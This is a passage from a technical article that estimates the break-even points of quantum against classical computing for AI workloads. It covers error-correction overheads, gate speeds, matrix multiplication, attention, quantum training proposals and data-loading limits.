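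The paper's more realistic example is simulated annealing, a method that looks for the best arrangement of many interacting parts by making small random changes. For a standard test problem with 512 parts, one quantum step takes about 2,600 Toffoli gates, or 440 milliseconds, while well-written classical code does a step in 7 nanoseconds. The quantum computer would have to run for 320 days to break even with one classical core. By then the classical computer would have taken 4 × 10^15 steps, far more than it needs to solve most problems of that size. A fair comparison would need a larger problem, on which the quantum computer would do even worse.

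| Speedup | Classical speed from parallel processors (S) | Break-even time, 100-gate routine | Break-even time, simulated annealing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic | 1 | 2.4 hours | 320 days |
| Quadratic | 1,000 | 100 days | 880 years |
| Quadratic | 1,000,000 | 280 years | 880,000 years |
| Cubic | 1 | 12 seconds | 58 minutes |
| Cubic | 1,000 | 6.4 minutes | 1.3 days |
| Cubic | 1,000,000 | 3.4 hours | 40 days |
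| Quartic | 1 | 1.4 seconds | 2.9 minutes |
| Quartic | 1,000 | 14 seconds | 29 minutes |
| Quartic | 1,000,000 | 2.3 minutes | 4.9 hours |

The cubic and quartic figures for annealing are hypothetical, because nobody expects annealing to have such a speedup, and few quartic speedups are known for any problem. But they show why the degree of the speedup matters so much. Using a thousand times more classical processors makes the break-even time a thousand times longer for a quadratic speedup, but only ten times longer for a quartic one.

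*Disentangling Hype from Practicality* (Hoefler, Häner and Troyer, 2023), by researchers at Microsoft and ETH Zurich, reaches the same conclusion by a different method. It compares a hypothetical quantum computer with a single classical chip the size of Nvidia's A100, allowing two weeks of running time. The quantum computer has 10,000 logical qubits, any two of which can interact directly, and a gate time of 10 microseconds. With a quadratic speedup, it is faster only if the routine contains no more than 0.2 of a 16-bit multiplication, so even one multiplication is too many. A cubic speedup allows up to 45,800 operations and a quartic one up to 2.8 million. Almost all the paper's assumptions favour the quantum computer, so the real limits are lower.

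Bitcoin shows how exponential and quadratic speedups differ in practice on the same quantum computer. Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues estimate that a superconducting machine could break the elliptic-curve signatures that protect bitcoin in 18 to 23 minutes, because Shor's algorithm gives an exponential speedup and needs only 70 to 90 million Toffoli gates. They see no credible quantum threat to bitcoin mining, which is a search problem for which Grover's algorithm offers only a quadratic speedup. *Kardashev scale Quantum Computing for Bitcoin Mining* (2026) also finds that classical mining hardware beats quantum hardware on both speed and cost.

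### The gap of 10^13 per dollar

Gundlach and colleagues calculated their gap of 10^13 by comparing how many operations a dollar buys on each kind of machine. IBM charged $1.60 a second for Falcon, a 27-qubit superconducting processor. Gundlach and colleagues assume that such a processor runs at about 2 million operations a second and that error correction slows it a hundredfold, giving roughly 10^4 logical operations per dollar. They raise this to 10^5 because gates can act on several qubits at once. A classical Nvidia H100 performs up to 2 × 10^15 FLOP/s and rents for $2 to $4 an hour, so a dollar buys about 10^18 FLOP. Dividing that by 10^5 gives 10^13.

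The weakest input is the price of the quantum computer. Falcon has no error correction, and its 27 qubits are far too few for even one logical qubit of distance 31. Gundlach and colleagues account for the time error correction takes but not the extra qubits it needs. In the 2021 design, a Toffoli gate takes about 23 qubit-seconds (the number of physical qubits in use multiplied by the time). At Falcon's price of 6 cents per qubit per second, one gate would cost about $1.40, and the gap would be closer to 10^18. But rental prices for small research machines are weak evidence of what large ones will cost, and mass production could make qubits much cheaper. Falcon costs about 1,900 times as much per hour as an H100. If the two cost the same, the gap would still be about 5 × 10^9.

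Counting one gate as one FLOP also favours the quantum computer. Hoefler and colleagues calculate that a 16-bit multiplication needs 200 CCZ states, and therefore 200 Toffoli gates, even ignoring additions and several other overheads. In actual FLOP, the gap per dollar would be a factor of about 2 × 10^15. This correction matters only when the quantum algorithm has to do the same arithmetic as the classical one. This is usually the case in a search, because both computers have to evaluate the same function for each candidate.

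The assumption about parallel work, by contrast, favors the GPU. An H100 reaches its top speed only when all its arithmetic units are busy. Hoefler and colleagues estimate that a problem in which each operation had to wait for the previous one would slow a GPU by a factor of about 100,000. The gap per dollar would then fall to around 10^8. They call this case extremely unrealistic, and it is unlike AI training.

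The exponent of 13 is therefore uncertain by several units in either direction. Hoefler and colleagues compared one quantum computer directly with one A100, without using prices, and found a gap of 1 to 2 × 10^10 for all three types of arithmetic they tested. For work that runs well in parallel, a gap of at least 10^10 is probably the safer figure. With a quadratic speedup, the break-even problem size is the square of the gap, so a gap of 10^10 gives a break-even size of about 10^20 classical steps, compared with 10^26 for a gap of 10^13.

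### Why faster gates matter more than extra qubits

Gundlach and colleagues break the 10^13 gap into three factors. Quantum gates are about 10^3 times slower than floating-point operations, error correction adds another factor of 10^2, and the GPU performs about 10^8 times more operations in parallel for the same money. Qubits that needed no error correction would reduce the gap only to 10^11. That is too large for better engineering alone to remove soon, but the break-even time can still fall quickly, because for a quadratic speedup it depends on the square of the gate time.

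Babbush and colleagues calculate how faster Toffoli gates would shorten the break-even time against a classical computer that runs 1,000 times faster by using parallel processors. In the annealing example, gates ten times faster would reduce it from 880 years to 8.8 years. Gates a hundred times faster would reduce it to 32 days, and gates a thousand times faster to 7.7 hours. With the 2026 paper's shorter gate time of 15 microseconds, the break-even time would be about seven years.

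Even with instant decoding, the machine has to measure a qubit before it can choose the next operation, and measuring a superconducting qubit takes about 100 nanoseconds. Gates could therefore be at most about 1,700 times faster than in the 2021 estimate. At that speed, the annealing example would break even in under three hours against the thousandfold classical speedup. But Babbush and colleagues say that annealing can in practice use processors that give a millionfold speedup, and breaking even against those would still take almost four months.

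Extra qubits help mainly when they make gates faster. A machine with room for more factories can produce magic states in parallel, which speeds up the computation by a factor of 10 to 100 in the 2021 analysis. Beyond that point, the reaction time limits the speed. Using more quantum computers is a poor substitute for faster gates. If P machines divide a Grover search over N items, each still needs about √(N/P) rounds, so 100 machines finish only 10 times sooner than one, whereas 100 classical processors finish the same search 100 times sooner than one classical processor.

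Lower physical error rates would reduce both the time and the number of physical qubits needed, because they allow a shorter code distance. By the formula that Su and colleagues use, cutting the physical error rate from 0.1% to 0.01% would let a distance of 13 protect a qubit about as well as a distance of 31 does at the higher rate. Each logical qubit would then need 338 physical qubits instead of 1,922, and a Toffoli gate in the 2021 design would take about 72 microseconds.

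### Gate speeds by type of hardware

Most of these estimates are based on superconducting circuits, which are among the fastest machines, with a cycle of about 1 microsecond. Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues put silicon and photonic qubits in the same fast group and describe basic operations on trapped ions and neutral atoms as roughly 100 to 1,000 times slower.

For trapped ions, the 2021 paper treats a cycle of 100 microseconds as an ambitious goal, partly because large machines would have to move ions or connect separate groups with light. At that speed, a Toffoli gate would take about 17 milliseconds. The break-even time for a quadratic speedup grows with the square of the gate time, so the example that took 2.4 hours on a superconducting machine would take almost three years. Ions have lower error rates and need less correction, but Gundlach and colleagues still find them at a disadvantage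 for every AI task they examined. IonQ's Aria, a commercial ion machine, takes about half a millisecond for a two-qubit gate.

Gate time understates how slow neutral-atom computers are, because the gate is a small part of the cycle. Gundlach and colleagues cite a gate time of about 400 nanoseconds, only ten times that of a superconducting gate, and a rental price about ten times lower. Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues assume cycles of 100 microseconds or longer. *Fast measurement of neutral atoms with a multi-atom gate* (2026) explains that the speed of these machines depends on moving and measuring the atoms, both of which are slow, and proposes a faster measurement that uses several atoms to produce more light.

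A slow machine can partly compensate by using more qubits, though they would not shorten its reaction time. In the same paper, producing a T state takes 50,000 qubit-cycles (physical qubits multiplied by cycles), and breaking a bitcoin signature in nine minutes requires about half a million T states a second. To produce them at that rate, a machine with 1-microsecond cycles needs 25,000 qubits, while one with 100-microsecond cycles needs 2.5 million.

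Photonic machines, which use particles of light as qubits, are the least certain case. Gundlach and colleagues think they could be faster than superconducting machines, but say their complications and resource needs are less well known. The researchers also say that their negative conclusion about matrix multiplication could change if photonic machines succeeded and somebody built a working QRAM.

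### What newer codes save

Much recent research aims to reduce the number of physical qubits per logical qubit. The surface code gives each logical qubit its own patch, while high-rate codes store many logical qubits in one shared block. Most high-rate codes are quantum low-density parity-check (qLDPC) codes. Each check still involves only a few qubits, but they may be far apart, so the hardware needs long-range connections or qubits that can move. *Strategic Plan for Neutral Atom Quantum Computation* (2026) reports that high-rate codes can cut the number of physical qubits by close to a factor of ten at a similar code distance.

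Some newer designs need far fewer physical qubits for each logical qubit. *Towards Ultra-High-Rate Quantum Error Correction with Reconfigurable Atom Arrays* (2026) describes a code that stores 1,156 logical qubits in 2,304 physical ones. In simulations with a physical error rate of 0.1%, each logical qubit failed about once in 10^13 cycles, although the simulations left out errors in idle qubits. *Quantum error correction at ultra-low overhead* (2026) introduces a similar family of codes that stores more than one logical qubit for every two data qubits. That ratio excludes the extra qubits that check for errors, so a full machine would need more qubits.

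Storing data is also easier than computing with it. *Neutral Atom Quantum Computing* (2026) notes that researchers have established the two-to-one ratio only for memory. Acting on a single logical qubit is harder when many share a block, and *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits* (2026) identifies this as the main challenge for its own design.

Designs that need fewer qubits often run more slowly. Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues discuss a design called Pinnacle, which would break a standard 2,048-bit encryption key with fewer than 100,000 superconducting qubits but would take nearly a month. It also needs each qubit to connect to ten others, and they consider a larger machine with four connections per qubit easier to build. *NeST* (2026) proposes moving electrons around a chip so that silicon qubits can use high-rate codes, which would reduce the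 number of physical qubits per logical qubit from about a thousand to ten or fewer. The paper gives a cycle time of just under 50 microseconds, compared with about 1 microsecond for the surface code on superconducting hardware. If gates took fifty times longer, the break-even time for an algorithm with a quadratic speedup would be 2,500 times longer.

Making magic states with fewer qubits and cycles speeds up a machine only until it reaches the limit set by its reaction time. In 2024, Craig Gidney, Noah Shutty and Cody Jones at Google proposed magic state cultivation, which grows a single T state inside an ordinary surface-code patch and tests it as it grows, instead of distilling many noisy states. They estimated that it takes about a tenth as many qubit-cycles as earlier methods. Across the two Google papers, the total appears to have fallen from about 23 million qubit-cycles per Toffoli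 gate in the 2021 design to about 200,000 in the 2026 one, at 50,000 per T state and the usual four T states per Toffoli. The comparison is not exact, because the later estimate is for a shorter algorithm that can tolerate poorer states. Still, a drop of this size lets a machine of moderate size run at the reaction-time limit.

### How uncertain the estimates are

Nearly all of these calculations assume a physical error rate of 0.1%. Nasir and Ahmad (2026), in *Standard estimators cannot represent fault-tolerant workloads at measured error rates*, collected published measurements from large superconducting chips and estimated a typical rate of about 0.4%. They then varied the error rate and four other hardware properties, and recalculated how many physical qubits a 2019 algorithm would need to break a 2,048-bit key. The median was about 100 million, compared with the usual figure of 20 million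 for that algorithm, and 90% of the results fell between 29 million and 1.2 billion.

Part of the increase comes from the researchers' judgement that a typical machine will be 1.3 times worse than the best published chips. Without this adjustment, the range still spans a factor of 23. The choice of cost model mattered less, since five models given the same inputs gave results within a factor of two of each other. Two widely used estimation tools, one from Microsoft and one from Google, gave no answer in 80 to 100% of cases because their default settings assume better hardware.

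Nasir and Ahmad report qubit counts, but error rates also affect running times. Under Su and colleagues' formula, an error rate of 0.4% would require a distance of about 157 to protect as well as distance 31 does at 0.1%. At that distance, a Toffoli gate in the 2021 design would take almost 900 microseconds, and the quadratic break-even times would be about 26 times longer. These numbers depend heavily on the formula's threshold. Because 0.4% is close to it, a slightly higher threshold would shorten the distance considerably.

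The estimates could also be too pessimistic. When Nasir and Ahmad tested their method on past data, error rates in 2024 and 2025 had fallen faster than it predicted. Their method also holds the algorithm fixed, and better algorithms and machine designs have changed the estimates more than anything else. The estimated number of physical qubits needed to break a 2,048-bit key fell from about a billion in 2012 to 20 million in 2019 and less than a million in 2025.

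This much uncertainty matters most for cubic speedups, whose break-even times in the annealing example range from an hour to 40 days. It makes little difference to the hardest quadratic cases, such as using Grover's algorithm to find a 256-bit encryption key, which would take about 10^32 years according to Nasir and Ahmad's model.

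## Which steps of AI training and use have known quantum speedups

When each quantum operation costs at least 10^10 times as much as a classical one, a quantum algorithm is worth running only if it saves a very large number of operations. The table below covers four of the steps that Gundlach and colleagues surveyed, using their present-day cost gap of 10^13 and ignoring constant factors. The sizes in the last column are approximate.

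| Step | Classical operations | Quantum operations | Break-even size | Size in practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trying N settings for a training run | N | √N | 10^26 settings | hundreds |
| Choosing the best of N actions | N | √N | 10^26 actions | up to about 10^5 |
| Multiplying two N × N matrices | N³ | N² | N = 10^13 | N = 10^4 |
| Attention over N fragments of text, of which k matter to each | N² | N^1.5 × √k | N = 10^26 × k | N = 10^6 |

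### Searching for settings and choosing actions

Hyperparameters are the settings that developers try out for a training run, such as the number of layers. A version of Grover's algorithm by Christoph Dürr and Peter Høyer finds the lowest value in a list of N in about √N steps. Searching 500 combinations of hyperparameters would therefore take about 22 trials instead of 500, but the cost gap is many times larger than this saving.

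The two methods cost the same when 10^13 × √N = N, which gives N = 10^26. If both machines need the same number of operations per trial, the cost of a trial doesn't affect this break-even size, but it does determine the total cost. At one dollar per trial on classical chips, a search of break-even size would cost 10^26 dollars on either machine.

Gundlach and colleagues also give two smaller thresholds, 10^24 for hyperparameter search and 10^20 for reinforcement learning. These correspond to gaps of 10^12 and 10^10 between quantum and classical hardware. The paper doesn't explain why the thresholds differ, but the gap in its model changes over time as both kinds of hardware improve, so the smaller figures probably describe future machines.

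Running time is another obstacle. The gap of 10^13 is based on a quantum computer that performs about 20,000 logical operations a second. At that speed, the 10^13 rounds of a break-even search would take 16 years even if each round were a single operation. In this application, each round would include a whole training run, or a substitute that needs less compute, carried out as a quantum circuit.

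The survey lists other conditions. Grover's algorithm fails easily if the same settings can give different results, so the developer would have to fix all the random choices in training beforehand. Without QRAM, the developer would have to use a small sample instead of the full training data. A blind search of N² settings would also have to give a better result than a smarter classical method that tries only N.

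Gundlach and colleagues see some hope in searching directly for the weights (the parameters) of a network in which each weight has only two possible values. Just 100 such weights allow about 10^30 combinations. Grover's algorithm would need almost 10^15 rounds to search them, which would take more than a thousand years at 20,000 rounds a second. Ordinary training can handle billions of weights because it follows the slope of the error instead of trying every combination.

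In reinforcement learning, a program learns from rewards which actions to take. One common method, Q-learning, estimates the value of every available action and picks the highest. Grover's algorithm could speed up that choice quadratically, but the lists of actions are short. A player of Go has at most 361 places to put a stone, and a language model chooses its next fragment of text from roughly 100,000 options. A quadratic speedup on 100,000 actions is a factor of about 300. In practice the gain would be smaller, because a neural network usually calculates the scores for all the actions in one pass, which leaves little to search.

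### Matrix multiplication

Multiplying two N × N matrices the ordinary way takes N³ multiplications. The quantum method that Gundlach and colleagues consider reads the entries from QRAM and takes about N²/ε steps, where ε is the error the user will accept. If we ignore ε and count each quantum step as 10^13 classical multiplications, the two methods break even when 10^13 × N² = N³, or N = 10^13.

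The matrices in a large language model are about 10^4 wide. At that width, the classical method takes 10^12 steps and the quantum method takes 10^8, but the quantum calculation still costs a billion times as much. To break even, the quantum method would need a matrix with 10^26 entries, and just writing them down would take a fifth as many steps as the operations used to train Grok 4.

The difference in time is just as large. At 20,000 operations a second, a quantum computer would need about 23 days to multiply two matrices 200,000 wide, while an H100 at full speed would need 16 seconds. Allowing a 1% error would raise the break-even width from 10^13 to 10^15. The more cautious gap of 10^10 would put the break-even width at 10^10, still a million times the width of today's matrices.

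Classical methods could also improve. Volker Strassen showed in 1969 that about N^2.81 multiplications are enough to multiply two N×N matrices, and the theoretical record is now N^2.371. The methods near the record have too much overhead to be useful in practice, but if that changed for one of them, the break-even width would rise to about 10^35. Most researchers in the field think a method close to N² is possible, which would remove nearly all of the quantum advantage.

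Larger quantum speedups exist when the user wants only one entry of the result, or a single statistic about it, but a neural network needs the whole result because the next layer uses it as input. HHL could in principle multiply a matrix by a single list of numbers in about N steps instead of N², but the break-even width is again 10^13. Developers also usually process many lists together, which makes classical chips more efficient.

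### A matrix method that needs no QRAM

Yao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the Complexity of Matrix Multiplication by Quantum Computing*, propose a method that loads the matrices with ordinary gates. Each entry of a matrix product is an inner product, found by multiplying two lists of numbers entry by entry and adding the results. To calculate one, the circuit loads the first list into the amplitudes of a few qubits, then runs the loading procedure for the second list in reverse. The amplitude of the all-zeros state then equals the inner product. If the lists are identical, the second operation undoes the first and every qubit returns to 0.

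Two more groups of qubits label the row and the column, so a single run puts all N² entries into superposition. For matrices 10^4 wide, this takes only 42 qubits but about 1.3 billion gates (N² × log₂ N). Yao and colleagues compare this gate count with the N^2.371 multiplications of the best classical method and find that the quantum method needs fewer operations above a width of about 1,000. They note that this ignores constant factors and compares quantum gates with classical multiplications. With a gap of 10^13 per operation and the ordinary N³ method as the baseline, the break-even width would be about 5 × 10^14.

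That figure leaves out the measurements needed to read the result. When Yao and colleagues include them, their own break-even width rises from about 10^3 to 10^9. Even 10^9 is probably much too low, because their formula for the number of measurements keeps the permitted error fixed as the matrices grow. The circuit spreads its probability over N² combinations of row and column, so no entry can have a probability above 1/N², which is one in a hundred million at a width of 10^4. Seeing each entry even once would therefore take at least N² runs. Those runs would use about N⁴ × log₂ N gates in total, more than the N³ operations of the ordinary method at any size.

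The same problem appears on a small scale in the paper's simulations, where typical errors reach about 10% for matrices only 64 wide. The measurements also give the square of each entry, which loses its sign. Yao and colleagues accept that classical methods may remain more efficient for any task that needs the whole matrix.

One approach keeps the results in quantum form from one layer of a network to the next and measures only at the end. A test on a 180-qubit superconducting processor used a small network that sorts iris flowers into two kinds. The network classified every flower correctly, although the median error in its numerical outputs was about 0.46. It had no activation functions, the nonlinear steps between layers. Without them, a stack of layers can do no more than a single layer, so the experiment provides little evidence about deep networks. Activation functions are hard to add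 because quantum gates are linear operations.

### Attention

Attention is the step in which a language model compares each fragment of text with the others to determine which are relevant to it. A text of N fragments requires about N² comparisons, each between two lists of d numbers. A 2023 quantum method uses Grover's algorithm to find the relevant fragments, assuming that at most k are relevant to any one fragment. It takes about N^1.5 × √k × d steps instead of N² × d, which reduces the number of steps by a factor of √(N/k).

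If a text has a million fragments (N) and 100 of them matter to each fragment (k), the saving is a factor of 100. Closing a gap of 10^13 would require N to be 10^26 times as large as k. Gundlach and colleagues put the training data of current language models at around 10^13 fragments. Even with k equal to 1, a single text would therefore have to be ten trillion times as long as everything the model was trained on. The assumption about k is also only approximately true, because standard attention gives every fragment at least a little weight.

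### Proposals for speeding up the whole of training

A larger saving would have to come from training as a whole. A 2019 proposal uses a quantum method to compute the inner products inside each neuron. A classical computer that trains a network with E connections for T rounds on M examples needs about T × M × E operations. The quantum version needs about (T × M)^1.5 × N, where N is the number of neurons, multiplied by factors that depend on the data and the accuracy.

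Llama 3 405B, a large model that Meta released in 2024, has about 16,000 connections per neuron, so a formula that depends on the number of neurons instead of connections saves a factor of 16,000. But the exponent of 1.5 adds a factor of √(T × M), which is about 3 million for 10^13 examples. The quantum computer would therefore need roughly 200 times as many steps as the classical one, even before accounting for the cost gap. Running a finished network avoids the extra factor, but a saving of 16,000 is still far too small to close that gap.

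Newton's method is another candidate for a quantum speedup. It uses the curvature of the error as well as its slope, so it needs fewer training steps, but it has to invert a matrix with as many rows and columns as the network has parameters. Quantum linear algebra might do this much faster. However, moving classical data in and out of the quantum computer still takes at least roughly one operation per parameter, and nobody has shown that the method would beat ordinary gradient descent.

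Exponential speedups exist for some learning problems. In *Quantum advantage for learning shallow neural networks with natural data distributions*, Lewis, Gilboa and McClean (2025) designed an efficient quantum algorithm for learning periodic neurons, whose output rises and falls repeatedly as the input grows. They proved that this problem is hard for classical gradient-based methods. The result covers only this kind of function and doesn't apply to training language models in general.

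### Training as a differential equation

The broadest claim of an exponential speedup for training comes from *Towards provably efficient quantum algorithms for large-scale machine-learning models* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2024). Training usually uses gradient descent, which repeatedly moves each parameter a small distance in the direction that reduces the error. When the steps are small, they trace a nearly smooth path that a differential equation can describe. Liu and colleagues propose using a quantum computer to solve for the whole path at once.

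This equation is nonlinear, because the change in one parameter depends on products of parameters, but HHL and similar algorithms solve only linear equations. Carleman linearisation gets around this by treating each product as a new variable. Suppose a network has a single parameter u, and each training step changes it to 0.9u + 0.1u². If v stands for u², the rule becomes 0.9u + 0.1v, which is linear. But v then needs its own rule. Its next value is (0.9u + 0.1u²)², or 0.81u² + 0.18u³ + 0.01u⁴, which adds u³ and u⁴ as new variables. These need rules too, and the list never ends, so the method drops all products above a chosen order, which introduces a small error.

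The number of variables grows very quickly. A network with 1,000 parameters has about a billion variables if the method keeps products of up to three parameters, and 100 training steps then give about 10^11 linear equations. This would be a very inefficient way to train a network on a classical computer. A quantum computer can store the 10^11 values as the amplitudes of 37 qubits, and its solver's running time depends on the logarithm of the number of equations. Liu and colleagues conclude that training time would grow only with a power of the logarithm of the number of parameters.

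This proposal, mentioned earlier, works only if most of the network's connections are missing and its parameters change very slowly. Training must also be "dissipative", meaning that small errors shrink from step to step instead of building up. Liu and colleagues found that large models generally behave this way early in training. They make no such claim for the later stages, so the quantum computer might speed up only the beginning.

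### The end-to-end cost of quantum training

Wolf, Sakhnenko and colleagues (2026), in *A Realistic End-to-End Runtime Crossover Estimation for Quantum-Enhanced Training*, calculated how large a model must be for Liu and colleagues' method to be faster than classical training, which the theoretical exponential speedup does not show. They used ResNet, a standard image-recognition network, took 100 training steps at a time with 2,048 examples per step, and kept products of up to three parameters. They assumed the conditions for dissipation hold. In their main case, only 100 weights are nonzero, however large the network is.

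Three comparisons cover progressively more of the work. The first two use a classical program that solves the same enlarged set of linear equations. The third uses stochastic gradient descent, the standard form of gradient descent, which uses a small batch of examples at each step.

| Work included on the quantum side | Classical baseline | Break-even number of parameters | Running time at break-even |
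|---|---|---|---|
| Solving the linear equations | Classical solver for the same equations | about 10^3 | about 10^9 seconds (32 years) |
| Solving, loading the input and reading out the weights | Classical solver for the same equations | about 10^6 | about 10^19 seconds |
| The whole training procedure | Stochastic gradient descent | about 10^21 | more than 10^20 seconds |

Wolf and colleagues put the break-even point for full training beyond 10^20 parameters and 10^19 seconds. The largest model in Gundlach and colleagues' survey, DeepSeek-V3, has about 7 × 10^11 parameters, so a network would have to be more than 100 million times larger to reach that point. A time of 10^19 seconds is over 300 billion years, more than twenty times the age of the universe.

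The early break-even point in the first comparison comes from a weak baseline, a classical solver that nobody would use to train a network. The computation it needs grows with the cube of the number of parameters, because it has to process all the extra variables that Carleman linearisation creates.

Reading out the weights accounts for most of the increase in running time between the first two comparisons. The solver leaves the weights in the amplitudes of a quantum state, and each measurement destroys that state. Recovering 100 weights to within 1% takes about 10^10 copies of the state, and the computer has to run the whole solver to make each copy. The number of copies grows with the cube of the number of weights, so 1,000 weights would take about 10^13.

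The third comparison includes the computation needed to set up the equations. A classical computer has to calculate the gradient (the slope of the error with respect to every parameter) at least once, and the work this takes grows in proportion to the size of the network, as it does in gradient descent. Ordinary training calculates a gradient at each of the 100 steps, while the quantum method calculates one for all 100. The exponential speedup is therefore lost, and the quantum method is at most about 100 times faster, however large the network. Wolf and colleagues note that some networks might have enough structure for a quantum computer to generate the equations without a full gradient, but they know of no way to do this for ordinary dense networks.

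The assumption of 100 nonzero weights is also very generous to the quantum method. If one weight in ten is nonzero and the comparison includes readout, the quantum method never breaks even. It keeps its advantage over the classical solver in the second comparison only if the number of nonzero weights grows more slowly than the fifth root of the number of parameters. The fifth root of a trillion is about 250, so nearly all the weights in a trillion-parameter model would have to be zero.

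The hardware assumptions mostly favour the quantum computer as well. Wolf and colleagues assume that a T gate takes 10 nanoseconds, a thousandth of the 10-microsecond reaction time in Google's recent estimates. They also assume a classical processor that performs a billion operations a second, about a millionth of an H100's top speed. Correcting both figures would raise the break-even size by a factor of up to 10^9.

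One assumption may instead overstate the quantum computer's running time. The estimate uses an older quantum solver because it is the only one with a published estimate of the resources it needs with error correction. Under the same settings, the solver that Liu and colleagues had in mind might need about 400,000 times fewer steps, if its constant factors are similar. With all three changes, the break-even size would still be above 10^24 parameters.

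Wolf and colleagues warn that the running times are for a single processor and that parallel computing could shorten them greatly. Classical training already runs in parallel on thousands of chips, but nobody has shown how to parallelize a quantum linear solver, so for now parallel computing would raise the break-even size. The study also doesn't establish whether a network trained by the quantum method would work as well as an ordinary one. Dissipation requires the error to curve upwards in every direction, a condition the researchers call unnatural for typical networks.

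### Quantum neural networks

A quantum neural network is a circuit with adjustable gate angles, which take the place of a network's weights. It is not designed to speed up an ordinary network. Many of these networks are variational algorithms, so researchers cannot calculate a break-even size and have to test the models instead.

Barren plateaus, regions where the slope of the training loss is close to zero, are the main obstacle to training larger circuits. In many circuits that start from random angles, the typical slope shrinks exponentially as the number of qubits grows. If the variance of the slope halves with each added qubit, detecting a typical slope on 50 qubits takes about 2^50, or 10^15, runs of the circuit. The problem tends to be worse in deeper circuits. Designers can avoid it by keeping circuits small or restricting their structure, but *Multi-head Quantum Neural Networks*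 (Amoussou, Aizpurua and colleagues, 2026) points out that the same restrictions may make a circuit easy to simulate on a classical computer, which would remove the need for a quantum one.

The best-known test of these models is *Better than classical?* (2024), by Joseph Bowles, Shahnawaz Ahmed and Maria Schuld. They simulated 12 popular quantum models on 160 small datasets, and standard classical models generally did better. They also removed entanglement from some of the quantum models. Entanglement links qubits so that their joint state can't be described one qubit at a time, and it is a large part of why quantum computers are hard to simulate. The models without it often did as well or better, which suggests that whatever success the quantum models had did not come from quantum effects.

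### Quantum modules inside language models

More recent experiments add small quantum circuits to existing language models. In 2025, one group replaced about 10% of the parameters of a 150-million-parameter model. Amoussou and colleagues, some of whom work for the quantum software company Multiverse Computing, did this with a 30-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen family. They replaced eight of its 48 blocks, the repeated units that make up a language model, with a single module, which removed 16% of the model's parameters.

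At each point in a text, the Qwen model passes a list of 2,048 numbers from block to block. The module mixes these numbers, divides them into 32 groups of 64, and gives each group to its own circuit of eight qubits, where the numbers set the angles of the gates. A trained classical step then combines the measurements from each circuit, and a second mixing step rejoins the groups. Of the module's 145,281 trainable parameters, only about 2,000 are angles of trainable circuit gates, while 90% belong to the classical step after measurement.

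The altered model predicted text almost as well as the original, with perplexity (a measure of prediction error) rising from 8.67 to 8.75 on a standard test set. But the researchers chose blocks from the middle of the model because removing those does little harm, and deleting the same eight blocks would save just as many parameters. They also trained the module for 20,000 steps and gave the original model no extra training.

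In a harder test, the researchers replaced a single block near the start of the model, which matters much more. The table gives perplexity on the same test set (lower is better), averaged across runs where they trained a version more than once.

| Version of the model | Perplexity | Training runs |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 8.67 | – |
| Block deleted | 11.94 | – |
| Only the classical mixing steps | 12.79 | 3 |
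| Full quantum module | 9.31 | 3 |
| Classical network of about the same size | 9.01 | 3 |
| Quantum module without entanglement | 9.00 | 2 |
| Quantum module with its circuits fixed at random angles | 9.08 | 1 |

The circuits and the step that reads them do help, since using the mixing steps alone was worse than deleting the block. But the module worked at least as well without entanglement or with untrained circuits, and a classical network of the same size beat the full version. There were few training runs, so the ranking of the last three versions is uncertain. Still, the pattern matches what Bowles, Ahmed and Schuld found in much smaller models. Amoussou and colleagues claim no quantum advantage and say they aimed to test whether such a model could be built and run at all.

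The module was trained entirely in classical simulation, which is easy for circuits of eight qubits, and the finished circuits were then run on a 156-qubit IBM processor. Each text fragment took three jobs of about 90 seconds each. Running the standard test set this way would take about a million jobs, or nearly three years.

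## Getting classical data into a quantum computer and answers out

Most of the exponential speedups in quantum machine learning assume that the data is already inside the quantum computer and that the user needs very little output. Wolf and colleagues found that training with a linear solver loses its speedup once they count the steps for loading the data and reading out the result.

A quantum computer can represent far more numbers than it can quickly load or read out. Forty qubits have about a trillion (10^12) amplitudes, each of which can represent a number, and an exponentially faster algorithm might process them all in a few thousand steps. But each gate has only a few adjustable settings, so setting a trillion amplitudes to arbitrary values takes roughly a trillion gates. Reading out the answer is also limited, because measuring 40 qubits yields only 40 bits. Alexander Holevo proved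 in 1973 that no measurement can extract more.

### Solving linear equations with amplitudes

Many of these speedups depend on HHL, a 2009 algorithm for solving equations of the form Ax = b, where A is a known matrix, b is a known list of numbers and x is the list of unknowns.

The equations 3x + y = 8 and x + 3y = 0 can be solved using the eigenvectors of their matrix, which are lists of numbers that the matrix stretches without changing their direction. The matrix multiplies (1, 1) by 4 and (1, −1) by 2. The right-hand side, (8, 0), equals 4 × (1, 1) + 4 × (1, −1). Dividing the first part by 4 and the second by 2 gives (1, 1) + 2 × (1, −1), or (3, −1), so x is 3 and y is −1.

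HHL does the same with amplitudes. It loads b into a quantum state and lets the qubits evolve as if A described the energy of a physical system. This writes the stretch factor of each part into spare qubits. HHL then rotates one more qubit by an amount that depends on the stretch factor, and measures that qubit. If the measurement succeeds, each part has been divided by its factor, and the remaining amplitudes are proportional to x.

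For n unknowns, Gundlach and colleagues put the quantum running time at roughly log n × κ × s, compared with n × κ × s for a good classical method. The condition number, κ, is the largest stretch factor divided by the smallest (2 in the example), and s is the largest number of nonzero entries in any row or column. With a trillion unknowns, the saving is a factor of about 25 billion, which only just covers a cost gap of 10^10 per operation and falls well short of covering a gap of 10^13.

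The computer scientist Scott Aaronson set out four conditions for the exponential speedup in a 2015 article, *Read the fine print*:

- The computer must be able to load b into amplitudes quickly.
- It must be able to simulate A efficiently, which usually means that A has few nonzero entries in each row.
- A must be well conditioned. If κ grows in proportion to n, so does the running time.
- The user must need only a summary of x, because reading out all n values takes at least about n runs.

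Zhao and colleagues give an example that could meet the last three. In a large electrical network, each junction connects to only a few others, so the matrix is mostly zeros. An engineer worried about overheating may want only the total heat given off in one part of the network, not the current in every wire. But the engineer still has to load all the measured resistances into the computer.

### The bucket brigade and its critics

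QRAM would solve the loading problem by looking up many addresses at once. Given the addresses 0 and 1 in the superposition a|0⟩ + b|1⟩, it returns a|0, m₀⟩ + b|1, m₁⟩, where m₀ and m₁ are the items stored at those addresses.

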